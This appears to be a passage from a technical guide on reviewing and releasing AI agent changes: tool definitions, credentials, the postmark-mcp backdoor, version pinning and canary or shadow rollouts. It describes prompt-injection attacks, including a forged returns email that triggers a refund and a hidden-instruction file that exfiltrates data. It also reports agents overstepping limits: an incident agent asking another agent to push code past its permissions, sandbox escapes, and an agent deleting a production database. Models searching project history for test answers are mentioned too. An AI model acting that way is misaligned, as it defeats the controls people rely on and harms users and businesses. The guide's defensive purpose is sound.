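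The person who approves an AgentCore proposal also has reason to want separate evidence. AWS's *Recommendations* explains that the customer chooses an evaluator, which the service uses as the reward signal when it rewrites the prompt. If the shop chose an evaluator that scores customer satisfaction, the service might well produce a prompt that makes the agent pay refunds too readily, which would raise the score. The approver should therefore check the proposal with a measure that the service didn't use in the rewrite, such as the share of refunds that follow the shop's policy.

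## Anthropic's incident-response agent: why a new tool is a new capability

AgentCore can rewrite a prompt so that a support agent pays refunds more readily, but only if the agent already has a tool for paying them. Adding that tool is a separate decision, and it is harder to judge because a list of tools doesn't fully show what an agent can do. For example, an agent at Anthropic once tried to get production code changed by a route that its permissions seemed to rule out.

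### A request on Slack

When an alert goes off at Anthropic, an agent running on the company's model, Claude, reads the production logs, looks for the cause, writes an incident report and sometimes drafts a fix. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, says the agent's three permissions let it write new documents, post in company channels and read production logs. It can't deploy its own fix, which must go through a separate system of agents and human reviewers.

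After a model upgrade, the agent, on its own initiative, messaged a Claude agent that could write code on the company's Slack and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate, one layer of Anthropic's wider review process, caught this as intended.

Clinton doesn't give a date, name the models or describe the fix. One incident isn't enough to show that the upgrade caused the behaviour, since the older model might have done the same on another day. But he mentions no new tool or permission, and the agent didn't need one. It could reach the code by posting in company channels, because another agent there could write code and might act on a message.

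An agent's capabilities therefore depend on its model, its tools and what those tools can reach. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. Claude models have escaped a sandbox (an isolated environment) to finish a task, and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) adds that the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model can't do, which go out of date as models improve. A broad permission that the current model has never misused may therefore be unsafe with the next one.

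Clinton concluded that the boundary should limit what a model can access and do, rather than rely on its instructions or people's beliefs about its capabilities. The gate worked because it protected the code, so it applied no matter which agent initiated a change. Anthropic responded without separating its agents, which now routinely message each other on Slack. Clinton recommends that agents coordinate in the same channels as people.

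### What a tool definition contains

Many AI applications connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A program called a server offers the tools, and the application passes their definitions to the model. In this format, the definition of the shop's new tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund a customer's order.",
  "inputSchema": {
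    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_number": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "reason": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["order_number", "amount", "reason"]
  }
}
```

The input schema lists the values the model must supply and their types. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification, also allows a display title, icons, an output schema, and annotations about how the tool behaves.

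The model sees the refund tool's definition but not the function's code. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) points out that models choose between tools using this kind of information. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) therefore treats tool schemas as instructions that shape behaviour. The reviewer has to read the definition and the function together, because faults can come from a mismatch between them. Here the definition doesn't specify whether `amount` is in dollars or cents. If the function expects dollars and the model sends 2000 for a $20 refund, the only protection against an excessive refund is the function's check against the order total.

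A developer can add a maximum amount to the schema, but the maximum limits payments only if a program rejects calls that exceed it. A sentence in the description, such as "for small refunds only", is only a request to the model. The specification requires servers to validate all inputs, control access and limit how often a model can call a tool.

The annotations look like the natural place for a reviewer to find out how dangerous a tool is. There are four yes-or-no hints.

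| Hint | What it describes | Default | Accurate value for `issue_refund` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes destroy something, as opposed to adding something | Yes | Arguably no |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | No | No |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems | Yes | Yes |

The defaults are cautious, but a developer can change them. A refund adds a payment and deletes nothing, so a developer could honestly set `destructiveHint` to "no". An application that warns users only about destructive tools would pay the refund without a warning. The corrected function subtracts earlier refunds, but repeating a call still isn't safe. If the support agent retries a $10 refund on a $50 order, the customer receives $20, because that is still within the order total.

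The hints in a tool's annotations can also be false. A post on the standard's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) warns that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. Under the specification, applications are not to trust annotations unless they trust the server. The tool's definition also has no field showing which credential the tool uses, though the credential can matter more than everything the definition does include.

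### What a tool adds to an agent

Suppose the support agent can already look up orders, track parcels, read customers' emails, search the shop's policies and pass a conversation to staff. Adding `issue_refund` lets it make payments, and also lets it combine payments with one or more of those five tools. A new tool added to *n* existing ones creates 2ⁿ − 1 such combinations, or 31 for the shop. Most are harmless, but the diff doesn't list any of them.

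The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a particularly dangerous combination of agent capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, a technique called prompt injection, and language models can't reliably tell these from the user's instructions. The attacker can therefore make an agent with all three capabilities read private data and send it to them. Model Context Protocol's post recounts that researchers demonstrated this with a malicious calendar event, a tool for reading the calendar and a tool for running code. The post concludes that the risk of a tool for searching email depends on the agent's other tools.

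Read-only access doesn't remove this risk. A coding agent at the software company Archestra can read Slack messages and data from the company's servers to investigate bugs. Orlando (2026) notes in *We fix small bugs by dropping a 🩀 in Slack* that the agent could still copy what it reads into a web request or a public code change, so the company had to build separate controls over where the data could go.

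At the shop, a stranger's text could trigger a payment. A fraudster orders a $45 toaster, keeps it, and sends the shop an email that looks like a note from its own returns department, saying the toaster has come back and the refund is approved. He then logs in and asks the support agent where his money is. The agent reads the emails about his order, finds the note and calls `issue_refund`. The function confirms that he is the customer and that $45 doesn't exceed the order total, so it pays the refund.

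An instruction to distrust emails would make the trick harder, but the function can stop it by checking the warehouse's record of returned goods, which customers can't edit. To prevent data theft, some people propose a more general rule that an agent that has read untrusted text must get human approval before any action that could leak information. If the shop applied that rule to payments, staff would have to approve every refund, because every conversation begins with text from a customer.

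### Credentials and short permissions

The tool's credential determines how much damage is possible if the function is faulty or someone bypasses it. In late April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, whose account bubbles.town summarises, the agent was working on a routine task outside production when a credential didn't match. To fix the problem, it deleted a storage volume using a token it had found in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete production storage, and the backups were in the same volume.

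A reviewer who approved that token as "access for managing domains" would have understood its purpose but underestimated what it could do. The shop has already reduced the support agent's access to the payment service from full access to refunds only. That credential can still refund every order the shop has ever taken, but the tool should refund only the orders of the customer in the conversation. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from the software security nonprofit OWASP, recommends that a tool act with the permissions of the particular user it serves. If the payment company doesn't offer credentials that narrow, only the function's code enforces the restriction, so that code deserves closer reading.

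Anthropic was similarly surprised by what a single permitted web address allowed. Its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, runs in an isolated virtual machine that can contact only approved addresses, which must include Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher reported an attack that used a malicious file containing hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The isolation had worked as designed, because the data went to an approved address. Anthropic now suggests thinking of each approved address as a "capability grant", since approving it permits every function available there. The company fixed the problem by allowing only requests that carry the session's own token.

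### The refund tool under review

Most of what the reviewer needs to know about `issue_refund` is outside the tool's definition, and much of it is outside the diff.

| Question | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|
| What can the tool change outside the conversation? | The function's code and the payment company's documentation |
| What else could its credential do? | The permission settings at the payment company |
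| How much can it pay in one call, and in one day? | Limits in the function or on the payment account |
| Can the shop reverse a mistake? | The payment company's rules, and whoever would have to recover the money |
| What can it do together with the other tools? | The full list of tools, and the people and agents that receive their output |
| Does its definition change how the model chooses other tools? | A test with and without the new tool |

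#### Limits and reversibility

If the tool can pay at most $50 per call and the shop allows 200 calls a day, the shop can lose at most $10,000 a day through it. That limit holds even for a fault nobody foresaw, and the business owner can decide whether the shop could afford the loss. A fault that starts on Friday morning and goes unnoticed until Monday could cost $30,000. If staff have rarely made more than 60 such refunds in a day, a limit of 80 calls would cut the daily maximum to $4,000 with little inconvenience to customers.

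The $50 limit should apply to the total refunded on an order, because a cap on each call would still let the support agent refund a $500 order in ten payments. All copies of the agent must also share one count of calls. If the shop runs four copies and each counts its own, the daily maximum becomes $40,000. When the tool reaches its limit, the agent should pass customers to staff and alert someone, because an unusual number of refunds may be the first sign of fraud.

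OWASP lists rate limits among the measures that reduce damage but don't prevent it. The shop can also make mistakes easier to reverse by holding each refund for a few hours before sending it to the payment company. Staff could cancel any that look wrong during that time, and customers who normally wait days for a refund would hardly notice the delay.

#### A standard for a tool with no predecessor

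The evaluation delta does little to show whether a new tool is good enough to release. The current version fails every case that requires a refund, so a new version that got only 60% of them right would show a gain of 60 points. In cases where the shop shouldn't pay, the current version never pays, so the new one can only match it or do worse.

The shop needs new cases and a standard fixed in advance. Wrong payments deserve the stricter limit, since a customer who is wrongly refused can still go to staff. If the true rate of wrong payments is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit for the rate:

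p ≈ 3 / n

With no wrong payments in 60 cases, the shop can be fairly confident only that the error rate is below 5%. If 200 customers a day ask for refunds, that could still mean up to ten wrong payments, or $500, a day. With 300 clean cases, the upper bound falls to 1%, or two wrong payments and $100 a day. Writing 300 cases would take 25 hours at five minutes each. The shop could reasonably start with fewer cases and a lower daily limit, then raise the limit as staff check real refunds.

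These percentages apply only to customers like those in the test cases. They are a poor guide to the risk from a fraudster who keeps rewording his request until it works. The daily limit is better protection against him.

The cases remain useful after release. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends retesting an agent after any change to its components, including a model update, the change that preceded the incident at Anthropic. When a real refund goes wrong, the team can turn the recording into another test. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a method that runs new code at chosen steps of a recorded failure and takes the results of all other steps from the recording. On six recorded failures, the tests detected the fault in every unprotected version and accepted the corrected ones. With the payment step taken from the recording, the shop could repeat such a test without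 sending any money.

#### How a new definition affects other choices

The model chooses among all its tools each time, so a new definition can change how it handles requests unrelated to the new tool's purpose. To measure how sensitive these choices are, Li and colleagues gave five models requests for common tasks, such as sending an email, along with two to five tools that could all do the job. In each main comparison, the tools differed in one respect, such as their descriptions or input names.

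Small differences between tools had large effects on which one the models chose. When one of two email tools had a recipient field named `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the models chose that tool in only 1% to 10% of trials. When the field was named `receiver`, they chose it in 35% to 51%. This is probably because `recipient_id` suggests an internal number, while the requests gave email addresses. Adding the same explanation of the field to both tools removed the drop. The models also tended to call a tool more often when its description explained the inputs. List order mattered too. When three tools for creating an issue differed only in name, four of the five models picked the first one listed in 79% to 96% of trials.

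Promotional wording in a tool's description also affects how often models use it. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models pairs of identical tools and added a sentence to one tool's description saying that it was the most effective and should be called whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, both old models by now, used that tool more than seven times as often as the other.

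The experiments used tools that did the same thing, so there was no wrong choice. The effect is probably much weaker when a request clearly needs one tool. When Li and colleagues asked for an email with a copy to a second person, all five models chose the only tool that could send copies, even when it came second in the list. But some of the requests the shop receives are ambiguous. If a kettle arrives broken, the support agent could refund it or pass the customer to staff. A description that calls `issue_refund` "the fastest way to resolve a complaint" could lead the agent to choose a refund in many such conversations.

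tianpan.co's *The Dependency Bomb in Your Tool Catalog* proposes a cheap test for this. The team writes down which tool the agent should call first for each of a set of standard requests, then runs the set with and without the new tool. A person reads every case where the choice changed. Some changes are the purpose of the new tool, such as a simple refund that no longer goes to staff. If a question about a late parcel now leads to a refund instead of a tracking lookup, the definition needs work. The shop should run each request several times, with the tools in the order that production uses, and treat any later edit to a description as a change in behaviour.

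### Agents that can already run any command

All of this assumes that the agent couldn't already pay refunds. Many coding agents have a shell, a tool that runs any command on a computer, so a narrow tool may add nothing they couldn't already do. *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* describes an agent that completed about the same share of tasks after its developer removed every tool except a shell and a media viewer. This is one developer's account of his own agent, but it fits the idea that a shell can replace many other tools.

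If the support agent had a shell on a machine that held the payment password, it could write its own refund request, and the objection would be correct that `issue_refund` adds no new effect. But the shell would already have given the agent the power to make payments, perhaps without anyone approving it. The new tool would still make payments more likely, because its definition presents refunds as part of the job.

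A narrow tool can even reduce risk if it replaces the shell. In OWASP's example, an application needs to write output to a file. A shell would also let the model run any other command, while a tool built to write that file can do only that. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives similar advice. Demand for such limits seems to be growing, since excessive agency rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

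The reduction depends on what the diff removes. If the coding agent adds `issue_refund` but leaves the shell in place, the function's limits don't apply to commands the support agent runs in the shell. The team has to remove the shell, or at least move the payment password to a service the shell can't reach. The reviewer can check this by trying to make a refund from the agent's environment without using the tool, which should fail.

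A narrow tool may also help an agent avoid mistakes, even if it adds no new power. In an *AT-AT* (2026) experiment, a telecom support agent looked up a customer by phone number and received three phone lines. In 7 of 30 attempts, it stopped at the first line, which wasn't the caller's. An automatic optimiser added a tool that went straight from the phone number to the right line, and the agent then succeeded in all five attempts. Five is a small sample, since an agent that fails 7 times in 30 would still succeed five times in a row about a quarter of the time. However, each added tool also gives the model another option to consider. Claude Code has about 20 tools, and Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* explains that the bar for adding another is high for this reason.

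It is also hard to judge how narrow a tool is. A message can contain any request, and its effect depends on who reads it, so permission to post in a channel may not be much narrower than permission to run commands. The shop's support agent has had a messaging tool from the beginning, which it uses to pass conversations to staff. If the shop later assigns some of those conversations to an AI agent that can change orders and issue store credit, the support agent will be able to request both. The support agent's code, prompt and tool list will not have changed, so the shop has to do the review when it connects the second agent.

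## The postmark-mcp package: why an approval must name a version

The shop's support agent could gain new powers from a second agent without any change to its own tool list. A tool can also change while its name, description and input format stay the same. This happened in September 2025, when an update to postmark-mcp, a package that let AI agents send email, began sending blind copies of users' messages to the package's author.

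The package was a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server carries out the model's tool calls. Developers download some servers and run them beside the agent, often from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. Other companies host the rest and offer them over the internet. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

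### One added line

Postmark delivers email for other companies' software. It kept its MCP server on GitHub and had not published it on npm. On 15 September 2025 someone else uploaded a copy to npm under the name `postmark-mcp`. Koi, the security company that discovered the backdoor, says the first 15 versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added the backdoor, a line that sent a blind copy (BCC) of each email to the package's author.

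Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) prints the full code of the later version 1.0.18. The line appears in the tool for ordinary emails but not in the one for template-based emails, so Koi's phrase "every email" is slightly too broad. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The package's author didn't answer Koi's questions but deleted the package. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and that its own service was unaffected. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider changing any passwords they had sent by email.

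Koi admits that its estimate of the damage is mostly guesswork. It starts from 1,500 downloads a week, assumes that 20% were in active use, and gets about 300 organisations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the package's author would have received 3,000 to 15,000 daily. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. So many versions were released in three days that one developer could account for several downloads, so 300 organisations is probably too high. Neither Koi, which sells software for screening such packages, nor Postmark says how many emails were copied.

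Koi also warns that a tool can behave well for months before it turns malicious. The postmark-mcp package behaved well for only about two days, so a rule against installing packages less than a month old would have blocked it.

### What an approval of "the email tool" covered

Suppose the shop had wanted its support agent to email customers, and a reviewer had approved `postmark-mcp` on 16 September after reading all of its code. The approval would have been reasonable. But if the shop's configuration listed the package without a version number, the next installation would have fetched the newest version, which no one at the shop had read.

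The agent couldn't have noticed the difference. The tool was still called `sendEmail` and still took a recipient, a subject and a body. The server's code added the blind copy after the model had made its call, then replied that the email had been sent. The shop's evaluation scores wouldn't have changed, because each customer still got the right email. A filter on network traffic would have missed the copies too, since they went out through Postmark's own service. To find the change, someone had to compare the new version's code with the old or look at the recipients in Postmark's log.

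The change from 1.0.15 to 1.0.16 looked like the safest kind of update. Under semantic versioning, a common convention, a publisher raises the first number for changes that break existing uses, the second for new features and the third for small fixes. A team that accepts small fixes automatically would therefore have installed 1.0.16. The package's version labels were also inconsistent. In Snyk's copy of 1.0.18, one file gives the version as 1.0.14 and the running server reports 1.0.0.

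The shop's approval should have named version 1.0.15, and its build should have installed only that version, a practice called pinning. Pinning also delays real security fixes, since they too arrive as small updates that someone must approve. A team can reduce the delay by having a program open a pull request for each update. The diff usually shows the new version number but not the package's own code, so the reviewer also has to compare the two published versions. Here that comparison would have revealed an unfamiliar email address. Waiting two weeks before accepting any update would also have worked, since the malicious versions were on npm for about eight days, but only because Koi was examining the package in the meantime.

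Pinning keeps a package at the chosen version, even if that version is malicious. A developer who first installed the package on 18 September and pinned 1.0.18 would have pinned the backdoor. Digital signatures have a similar limit. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) explains that a signature proves who published a package and that nobody has altered it since, but it covers a hidden routine along with the rest of the code. The publisher of `postmark-mcp` could have signed both the clean and the malicious version with the same key.

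### Identifying a whole agent by its hash

An email tool is one of several parts of an agent that can change after approval, and the shop has to pin seven of them together.

| Part | What the shop records | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Hash of the files, including exact library versions | The outside services it calls |
| Prompt | Hash of the full text | Messages and notes added during a conversation |
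| Model | Hash of its parameters, or the provider's version name if the shop rents it | A rented model behind the same name |
| Tool definitions | Hash of each name, description and input format | What a hosted server sends tomorrow |
| Tool code | Hash of the installed package | Code that another company runs |
| Settings | Hash of permissions, limits and feature flags | Anything an administrator changes by hand |
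| Evaluation cases | Hash of the cases and graders | What real customers ask |

The evaluation cases never run in production, but a result of 420 out of 500 means little unless the reviewer knows which 500 cases the team used.

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whatever the size of the file. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single letter gives a completely different one. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, about 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share one. The shop can hash each part, write the results in a fixed order in a list called a manifest, and then hash the list:

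bundle hash = SHA-256(code hash, prompt hash, model version, …, evaluation hash)

If any part changes, the bundle hash changes too, and comparing the old and new manifests shows which part changed. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes such a manifest for tools. It also covers feature flags and the versions of other services the tool depends on. Passwords appear only as version identifiers, so the manifest doesn't reveal them. The operator decides what to include, and a setting the operator overlooks can change without affecting the hash.

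Separate approvals for the seven parts would be weaker than one approval for the bundle. If each part has an old and a new version, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and the team has probably tested two. One reviewer could approve a prompt that tells the support agent to give amounts in cents while another approves a refund function that expects dollars.

When the pipeline deploys the agent, it should recalculate the hash and stop if the result doesn't match the approved hash. Otherwise the approval would also cover versions the reviewer never saw. Even correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt cancels the approval, but the reviewer only has to read what changed since the last approved version, which takes a minute for a spelling mistake. Small changes shouldn't be exempt, because the `postmark-mcp` backdoor was a one-line change.

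All this is easier if the team keeps the whole agent in files. *Agyn*, a 2026 paper on an open-source agent platform, notes that many vendors keep prompts and tools in web consoles, outside code review. Its platform puts the prompt, model, tools and secrets into configuration files that engineers can review and roll back. A new configuration takes effect at the next message without a restart, so the approval has to come before anyone applies it. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a record of an agent's tools, credentials, memory and data access that a team can compare, sign and attach to its release decision. Ge and colleagues describe a customer-management system that links each prompt's hash to its approval and deployment time.

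The approved bundle may still not match what runs. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) recommends a separate record at the start of each run, because local settings, project instructions or the choice of model can differ from the release. If the shop stores the bundle hash with every conversation, its engineers can tell which version issued a wrong refund, even when two versions were in use that day.

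### Old and new versions in a registry

A tool registry is a catalogue of the tools that a company's agents may use and the versions of each. Suppose the shop later has two agents that pay refunds. Version 1.4 of `issue_refund` takes amounts in dollars and version 2.0 takes cents. The registry keeps both, and each agent's manifest specifies the version its team tested. If the registry replaced 1.4 with 2.0, an agent that still sends `20` for a $20 refund would pay the customer 20 cents.

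AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP01 Implement tool registry and catalog management* recommends refusing to register tools with incomplete documentation, keeping several versions active during a transition, and warning dependent teams before retiring an old version. A company should also store each version's code. When the author of `postmark-mcp` deleted the package, the clean versions disappeared from npm along with the malicious ones, so a team that had recorded only "1.0.15" could no longer download it. The registry also needs to block versions with known faults but keep their records, so that nobody returns to one in an emergency.

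The official MCP Registry, which is still in preview, does part of this. According to Model Context Protocol, each published version must have a unique version string, and its entry cannot change after publication. But the entry usually points to a package stored elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* requires a hash for only one format, MCPB, and relies on the application to check it before installation. For npm packages, the registry checks that the package names the same server as the entry, which confirms ownership but not what the code does.

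The registry also doesn't version tool definitions, so *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), which compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive server versions, couldn't determine from the registry whether the tools themselves had changed. Tools often change between versions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the latest versions of the servers it studied had modified 32.5% of their original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. Most of those changes were presumably ordinary maintenance, so a team can't treat every changed tool as an attack and needs a routine for approving updates.

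### What rollback leaves behind

With a complete manifest, rollback means deploying an earlier bundle whose hash the team has already approved. Returning to version 1.0.15 of `postmark-mcp` would have stopped it from sending copies of a user's emails to the package's author. The author would still have had the emails already copied, and any passwords in them would have needed replacing. Rollback also doesn't reverse refunds already paid. Deleting the package from npm didn't stop the copying, because existing installations kept running.

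Changing versions can also cause the software to misread stored data. Suppose version 2.0 of `issue_refund` also records past refunds in cents. A customer gets $20 back on a $50 order, and the function stores `2000`. After a rollback, version 1.4 would read this as $2,000, more than the order was worth, and block any further refund. The upgrade itself could cost the shop more, because version 2.0 would read an old $20 refund, stored as `20`, as 20 cents and allow another $49.80, for a total of $69.80 on a $50 order.

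Engineers can avoid both errors by first releasing a version that stores the unit with each amount and can read either format. They can switch to cents in a later release. Before approving the change, the reviewer should ask whether anyone has run the old version on data that the new one wrote. A rollback rehearsal with an empty test database would pass without revealing the problem.

Unfinished work causes similar trouble. If a refund of `2000` is waiting for a member of staff when the rollback happens, version 1.4 would try to pay $2,000, and only the check against the order total would prevent it. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* proposes checking whether a waiting call may still run on the version now in place. The agent may also have promised refunds to customers in the middle of a conversation before losing the tool, so the old prompt has to send them to staff.

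If the shop rents its model and the provider has since withdrawn it, nobody can run the old bundle described in the manifest. The team should redeploy its known-good version in a test environment from time to time and choose a replacement version before the model's retirement date. Ge and colleagues also describe a system in which alerts can suspend an agent automatically. At the shop, this would limit the damage while engineers work out whether the old version can read the new data.

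### Hosted tools and models that change without notice

When another company runs a tool, the team using it has no package to hash. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server change its list of tools. A server that offers change notices should send them, but only to applications that have subscribed. A tool definition has no field for a version or a hash. The July 2026 revision added a hint about how long an application can reuse a tool list, but Model Context Protocol's *TTL for List Results* calls the hint an estimate, and the server may change its tools sooner. The official registry also does not verify that an entry's publisher controls the remote address listed in the entry, according to Model Context Protocol.

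The proposal SEP-1766 would make servers publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool. It was still open in May 2026, according to *ADR-004* (2026), a design document from MCP Hangar, a project that builds controls for MCP. Model Context Protocol's index of proposals, with entries up to October 2026, lists no accepted or final proposal on tool versions or hashes. MCP Hangar decided not to wait and designed a system in which an administrator approves each new hash. The company using it chooses whether a mismatch leads to a log entry, a warning or a block. MCP Hangar's developers rejected the easier option of trusting the first hash the system receives. mcpseal, a small free program, keeps approved hashes in a file beside a project's code and blocks any tool whose description or input format has changed.

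Both hash the definitions that a server sends, so they would probably have accepted `postmark-mcp` 1.0.16. They do protect against a rewritten description that steers the model towards a harmful call. For a hosted tool, the definition may be all that a customer can hash. The provider could publish a hash of its code, but customers would have to trust that the server was running that code.

Customers can instead test how a tool behaves. *ProbeID* (2026) sent repeated test calls to 18 MCP servers and checked them again a day later. Of 59 tools, 4 had changed by more than their usual variation, but 3 of those belonged to a weather service, whose answers are supposed to change. Test calls can therefore reveal changes that pinning a version would miss, but they also raise some false alarms. Tests that compared only the tool's replies wouldn't have exposed the blind copies, because the replies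 stayed the same. For a tool that handles money or private messages, the shop should either run its own copy or regularly check a record that the tool's developer doesn't control, such as the payment company's statement.

Rented models are harder to pin to one version. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes that providers issue a certificate tying a model's name to a particular version, but this is only a concept so far. For now, the shop can use the most specific version name its provider offers and avoid names that always point to the newest model. It can also run its evaluation suite every night on the unchanged agent, which would reveal a large drop in quality. One low score may be due to chance, so the team should repeat the run before acting. If the score stays low and the bundle hash is the same, something outside the bundle has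 probably changed, and the team should suspend the approval until it finds the cause.

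## Google Cloud's June 2025 outage: limited release before full release

A bundle hash identifies the running version, but an unchanged version can still fail on new data. On 12 June 2025, code that Google had deployed two weeks earlier crashed in every region of its cloud at once, causing errors in Gmail, Google Meet and dozens of cloud products. Google's incident report doesn't mention AI, but the case is relevant here because Google had rolled the code out gradually, as recommended, and still missed the fault.

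### The fault that a gradual rollout missed

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a company whose online checkout the outage disrupted, reproduces Google's report in full. Requests from other companies' software to Google Cloud pass through a program called Service Control, which checks permissions and usage quotas. On 29 May, Google added a feature for extra quota checks and deployed it region by region. The new code contained a fault in a part that would run only after a particular kind of policy change. Nobody made such a change during the rollout, so the faulty code never ran and every region looked healthy.

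On 12 June a policy change arrived with some fields left blank by mistake. Google first described the change, on its status dashboard (2025), as an automated quota update. The new code had no error handling for blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again.

| Pacific time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| About 10:45 | The policy change enters the database and reaches every region within seconds |
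| 10:49 | Official start of the outage |
| Within 10 minutes | Engineers identify the cause |
| After about 25 minutes | A switch that turns off the faulty code is ready |
| Within 40 minutes | The switch has reached all regions, and smaller ones begin to recover |
| 12:48 | Every region except Iowa has recovered from the main fault |
| 13:49 | Official end, after three hours |

Some accounts give a longer duration. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) lists 7 hours and 27 minutes, probably because a few products recovered well after the main fault.

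When Google withdrew the code, so many copies of Service Control restarted together in Iowa that they overloaded the database they all read from. Google's first public notice came about an hour late because the outage had taken down the system for publishing notices. The shop should therefore make sure that the switch for `issue_refund` works even when the support agent's servers are down.

### What a feature flag would have changed

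Google concluded that with a feature flag, it could have turned on the new checks gradually, starting with internal projects, and would have caught the fault in staging, a test environment used before production. That is probably right, but only if someone had also tried a policy with blank fields there. A flag controls who is exposed to new code, but it doesn't make the code run. If Google had seen no errors for two weeks and then turned the flag on everywhere, the blank fields would have done the same damage.

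The code did have an off switch, which Google calls a "red button". It shortened the outage but couldn't prevent it, because the new checks were on from the start. With a flag that is off by default, someone has to decide that the feature is ready before turning it on.

Google had also released the code region by region, but not the data. It promised to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that start switched off, and to spread global data in steps. The shop's support agent similarly searches a returns policy that staff can edit without changing the agent's bundle hash. If someone accidentally deleted the time limit for returns, the mistake would immediately affect every conversation, so the shop should try policy edits on a small group as well.

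Another of Google's remedies would be wrong for refunds. Google wants Service Control to let requests through when a quota check breaks, since blocking everyone is worse than briefly exceeding a quota. If a check in the refund function breaks, the function should withhold the refund and pass the customer to staff.

### Forms of soft deploy

"Soft deploy" has no standard definition, and the related terms overlap. *Feature flags*, in Effective DevOps with AWS, treats "dark launch" as another name for feature flags and says they allow a "soft launch". Here, a soft deploy means running a new version in production with its effects switched off or limited to a few users. An approval should specify which of the two it allows, because "approved for soft deploy" could otherwise describe a tool that nobody can use or one that pays real money to thousands of customers.

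The shop could divide the work like this:

| Form | What it can detect | Who decides to proceed | What triggers withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code present but switched off | Crashes on start-up, conflicts with existing code | The engineer responsible for the deployment | New errors in the existing service |
| Shadow mode | Bad answers and proposed actions on real requests | The reviewer, after reading cases where the versions differ | A proposed refund to an unidentified person, or a slower live service |
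| Staff only | Confusing behaviour and faults in ordinary use | The product's owner | A wrong payment or repeated complaints |
| Small share of customers | Frequent or severe faults with real customers | The reviewer and the business owner | An automatic alarm or a confirmed wrong refund |
| Wider stages | Smaller losses of quality, faults under heavy load | The pipeline within approved limits, otherwise a person | The same alarms, or a significant loss against the old version |

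#### Switched off

Hodgson (2017) explains in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* that a flag's setting can depend on the user, so the same deployment can have a feature off for customers and on for staff.

Turning off an agent's flag should block the payment, remove the definition of `issue_refund` and restore the old prompt together. If it only blocks the payment, the model still has the tool definition and the new prompt, so the support agent will offer refunds and then fail to pay them.

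#### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the system sends a copy of each real request to the new version and records the output, but shows the user only the current version's answer. According to tianpan.co (2026), comparing the two versions' outputs can reveal broken formats, frequent refusals and false statements on common questions. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks* recommends shadow mode for finding faults that a test environment can't reproduce. The main drawback is having to run two models on the same requests.

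If the agent can act, the new version's actions need to be blocked as well as its text hidden. A shadow copy with a working payment credential would send real refunds without telling customers. The shadow copy needs a stand-in for `issue_refund` that records the order number and amount but cannot access the payment service.

#### A small share of customers

Engineers call a release to a small group a canary release. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as a partial, time-limited deployment together with its evaluation. The team compares the new version with the old one over the same period, because comparing Monday with the previous Sunday would mix the effect of the change with the effect of the weekend. It also has to separate the results by version. If the new version fails 20% of requests but handles only 5% of traffic, the overall error rate rises by one percentage point,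 which is easy to miss.

Hodgson suggests choosing the group at random by user ID, so that each person stays on one version. tianpan.co recommends fixing the version at the start of each session or task. For refunds, the version should be assigned by customer, because a fraudster could otherwise keep opening new chats until he reached the agent that pays.

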